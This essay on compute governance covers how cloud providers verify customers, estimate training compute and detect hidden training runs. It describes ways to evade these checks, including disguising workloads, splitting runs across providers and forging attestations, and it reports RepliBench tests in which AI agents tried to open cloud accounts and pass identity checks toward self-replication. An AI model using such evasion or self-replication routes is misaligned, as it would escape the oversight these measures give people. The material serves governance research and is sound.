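A cloud provider knows its own hardware best. A customer can give a false name, but it can't mislead the provider about how many chips it rents. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. That traffic can suggest whether machines elsewhere are working on the same task.

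Providers' terms generally bar staff from accessing a customer's code and data unless the customer agrees, the cluster needs repair or the law compels access. A provider therefore can't confirm what data a model was trained on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a provider could not have confirmed which threshold applied to a customer's model.

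Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which they install all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network and electricity supply, but may lose the readings it would otherwise take from inside the machine.

### Names, owners and resellers

Even a small provider can buy an identity check. The German hosting company Hetzner has added one from the Lithuanian firm iDenfy, according to The Paypers' *Hetzner integrates iDenfy KYC for cloud onboarding verification*. New customers submit an official identity document and take a selfie. The software checks that the person is live and compares the document with more than 3,000 known types, while human reviewers handle doubtful cases. iDenfy claims 99.8% accuracy and doesn't charge for customers it rejects.

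A check like this shows that a real person opened the account, but not whose money pays for it. Suppose a new company in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s for a year. Its director has a genuine passport and passes the selfie test. The provider can look up the company's registration, but the *Global Shell Games* experiment found that it is not hard to obtain a company whose real owner nobody has identified. Log-in addresses, time zones and language settings might offer clues, though a careful customer can falsify them.

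The source of the money is probably a better clue. At $2 per chip-hour the rental costs about $35 million, which a company with three employees must be getting from someone else. The provider can refuse to sign until it has seen audited accounts and the names of the investors. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Even if such a report cost $50,000, it would add little to a $35 million contract, but no provider could afford the same checks on a customer who spends $500 a month.

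Reselling divides information about customers between the operator and the reseller. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips and passes them on to 50 customers, the operator's billing system shows a single customer with enough chips to train a frontier model. The operator may be able to see from network traffic that 4,000 of the chips are working together, but it doesn't know who is using them. The reseller knows its customers' names but may not have the traffic data. Somebody has to combine the two sets of records to learn that one named company is running a job on 4,000 chips, and a rule on reselling would have to specify who does this.

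Small providers may ask customers fewer questions than large clouds, but heavy duties would burden them most, as the Diffusion Rule's security standards would have. Heim and colleagues want standards bodies to help with common methods and free software. That would make it cheaper to measure workloads, but not to investigate an owner who doesn't want to be found.

### How much computing a customer has used

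The estimate from customers' bills that Egan and Heim proposed rests on a simple formula:

$$C = N \times P \times U \times T$$

$C$ is the total number of operations, $N$ the number of chips, $P$ each chip's peak speed in operations per second, $U$ the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips actually achieve) and $T$ the time in seconds. For 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the time needed to reach 10²⁶ operations is

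$$T = \frac{10^{26}}{30{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 98\ \text{days}$$

The provider takes the number of chips ($N$) and the rental time ($T$) from the bill, and the peak speed of each chip ($P$) from its specifications. It has to assume the utilisation ($U$) or measure how busy the chips are. The assumption makes a large difference, since the same run would take 130 days at 30% utilisation and 78 days at 50%. With 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast, the run could take about 49 days at 40% utilisation.

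Heim and colleagues give an example in which a customer reaches 10²⁶ operations by running about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Those figures imply a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip. At the 989 trillion used above, the same cluster would finish in 57 days. Two honest providers could therefore disagree about whether a customer had crossed a legal threshold, unless the regulator specified which speed to use for each chip.

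The provider also can't tell from the bill how the customer divided up its computing. Training five models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each produces the same total as training one with 10²⁶. So the estimate is an upper limit on the operations the customer used there to train any single model, which is good enough for deciding whom to question.

**Work split between providers.** An upper limit on a customer's computing at one provider does not cover chips the customer rents from another. The table shows the 98-day run split in several ways, assuming that splitting wastes no computing power.

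| How the customer divides the run | H100s at each provider | Days at each provider | Operations each provider counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 30,000 | 98 | 10²⁶ |
| Two providers at the same time | 15,000 | 98 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Two providers, one after the other | 30,000 | 49 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten providers at the same time | 3,000 | 98 | 10²⁵ |

Only the undivided run reaches 10²⁶ at any one provider. But a customer that uses two providers in turn still needs 30,000 chips at each, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A limit on capacity is also harder to avoid by splitting the run. In the last row, each of the ten providers still rents out about four times as many H100s as the November 2026 rule allows without a licence under its 12 million TPP threshold.

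Heim and colleagues doubted in 2024 that splitting work between providers would be an effective way for frontier developers to stay under a computing threshold. Each new generation of models had needed roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so a threshold set just above existing models would force a developer to find more than ten providers with enough spare chips. This argument depends on regulators raising the threshold as models grow. If they don't, the threshold will also cover ordinary developers, many of whom need only slightly more computing than the limit and could split their work between two or three providers.

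Newer training methods make it easier to split a training run across distant sites because the sites need to exchange data much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that a provider might detect a split run from the volume and destination of its customer's traffic, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, sees distributed training as a serious threat to rules that assume training takes place in large clusters, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing and registration thresholds that count memory as well as computing power.

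### Telling training from other work

A customer with 30,000 chips might be training a model or using a finished one to answer millions of users' questions (inference). In large-scale training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls regularly. During inference, the load depends on when users' requests arrive and is less regular.

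Software can learn to tell training from other workloads using readings that every recent Nvidia data-centre chip provides. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their program for classifying the runs was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

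Those error rates are more of a problem in a real data centre, where undeclared training is presumably rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are undeclared training. The classifier would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 30 other jobs, so three flags in four would be wrong. In the experiment, 97% of flags were right, largely because well over half of the runs were training. A provider can tolerate 30 mistakes if it only asks the affected customers a question. Reporting them all to the government or cutting off their service would be much worse.

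**Disguised training.** Customers with something to hide may alter their work to make it look innocent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier still did well on most kinds of disguise that were new to it, but its accuracy on the hardest fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements with a probe clamped around a chip's power cable. The chip's user can't tamper with this probe through software. They reached 97% accuracy on models that were new to their classifier. Their hardest disguise lowered detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but an additional test designed for that disguise raised detection to at least 98%.

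That looks like an arms race in which the defender can catch up once it knows how a disguise works. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, which makes them expensive for a customer renting chips by the hour.

A provider can also ask what a customer intends to run and then check for anything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU during permitted work and fitted a program to those recordings alone. The program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

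One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a low rate for one chip, but at that rate 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, so a provider could ignore isolated alarms, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model. The method also needs trustworthy recordings of the permitted work. If those recordings are contaminated with training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

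A single power meter for a whole site is simpler than a probe on every chip, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how well it might detect training. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, a test using five minutes of data detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the test ran every five minutes, that rate would mean about three false alarms a day. A stricter test, using a full day of data, caught at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise the researchers found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

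In their small-scale training tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If the same held for the run on 30,000 H100s, it would take six to twelve months instead of 98 days. But the power readings were simulated, and other machinery with a regular cycle could set off the same alarm.

Nobody seems to have published a test on a working cluster of frontier size. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to use hardware in more similar ways. Developers already do part of their training by having a model produce many answers, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones.

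For now, a cloud provider has an advantage over an outside inspector because it can phone the customer. If it checks customers' declarations as Heim and colleagues propose, its staff can follow up on unclear cases, so the classifier only needs to flag which customers to call.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. But a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it from memory. Confidential computing, which RAND recommends for model weights, prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the machine's other software can't read.

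The processor first computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of the program it meant to run. If the two match, the customer sends the key that unlocks its data. The provider's administrators can still switch the machine off, but they can't read what is inside.

Preventing a provider from reading its customers' content has a limited effect on regulators, because providers rarely inspect content anyway. The provider can still see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power they draw, and the volume of traffic, so it can estimate the size of a run. However, an investigator with a warrant for the content can no longer get a readable copy from the provider.

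A customer can also use the technique to prove facts about its work. Suppose the law requires a safety test on every large model. The protected area loads the official test program, runs it on the model and signs a statement with the score and the fingerprints of both the program and the model. The regulator can then confirm that this model received this score without seeing the weights. Heim and colleagues also mention proofs that a developer did or did not use a certain data set, or used no more than a certain amount of computing power. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

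A proof about one computing job doesn't show what else the customer ran on other machines. To show that it trained no other models, a customer would have to account for all the computing it rented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed chip architecture intended to support such proofs, but the design is at an early stage. Even a complete account of one provider's chips would not cover chips at other providers.

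Someone with physical access to the hardware can forge these proofs with an attack such as TEE.fail. A customer who rents from an honest provider never touches the server, so the customer's proof is fairly reliable. A regulator should be more sceptical when a data centre's operator is proving something about itself.

### AI agents as customers

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can already fill in a cloud provider's sign-up form. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether models could copy themselves across the internet. *RepliBench* gave seven leading models tasks such as opening a simulated Amazon cloud account with email and text-message verification. The models were good at navigating providers' websites and choosing suitable machines.

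They failed completely at the identity check, which required a photograph of an invented person and a matching identity document. Many of their attempts were crude drawings. UK AISI did not expect the failures to last, because developers had released better image generators after the tests.

It seems to have been right. UK AISI reported that several of the abilities needed for self-replication were improving by the third quarter of 2025, though only in controlled, simplified settings. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks among the tasks at which models were increasingly successful. Those results are about a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do.

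The RepliBench check was simple, and a commercial check that looks for a live face should be harder to fool. But the results weaken the case for accepting a photograph and a scanned document as proof of identity, whether an agent or a human fraudster sends them. A provider can insist on meeting customers who rent the largest clusters, but an agent renting eight chips by credit card would never face that requirement, and it might face no check under a law that exempts small customers.

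Most AI agents that rent computers will presumably do so with permission, through the account of a company that has passed every check. The provider then has accurate records about the company but may not know that a program is placing the orders, or which employee instructed it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites have the same problem, because a server can detect the intermediary through which an agent connects but not the user behind it. A cloud provider could at least require each business customer to name a person responsible for whatever its agents rent.

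### Customers' privacy and trade secrets

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to most identity mandates in AI. Its paper *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that they would discourage speech, slow innovation and put private information at risk. It gives the example of an AI developer that must ask a business customer how many of its accounts will do cyber security work, and what kind. According to the paper, regulators couldn't easily separate dangerous work from routine work, so their rules would probably cover too much, and some companies would avoid the field altogether. Cato wants governments to try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security first.

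This is a good argument against making a provider judge its customers' purposes. It applies less well to a rule triggered by the number of chips, which requires no judgement about purpose and affects very few customers. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers report a customer only when they reasonably suspect a violation, and that they keep the underlying measurements private.

However, the few large companies that such a rule would cover have trade secrets. From a developer's chip count and the start date of its training run, a rival could infer how big the developer's next model will be and roughly when to expect it. Some of the largest providers build competing models, so the employee who reads the measurements may work for that rival. A provider could keep those employees apart from its own AI developers, or have software classify the measurements and report only a category,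 such as "large training run".

Detailed measurements can reveal much more than a category. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. A probe installed to protect confidentiality could therefore be used to breach it. Coarser readings should reduce this danger and may be good enough, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

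Foreign customers also worry about who else can demand the records. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that American providers should report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. Confidential computing would protect the customer's code and data from such orders, but not its name, bills or log-in records, which the provider must be able to read.
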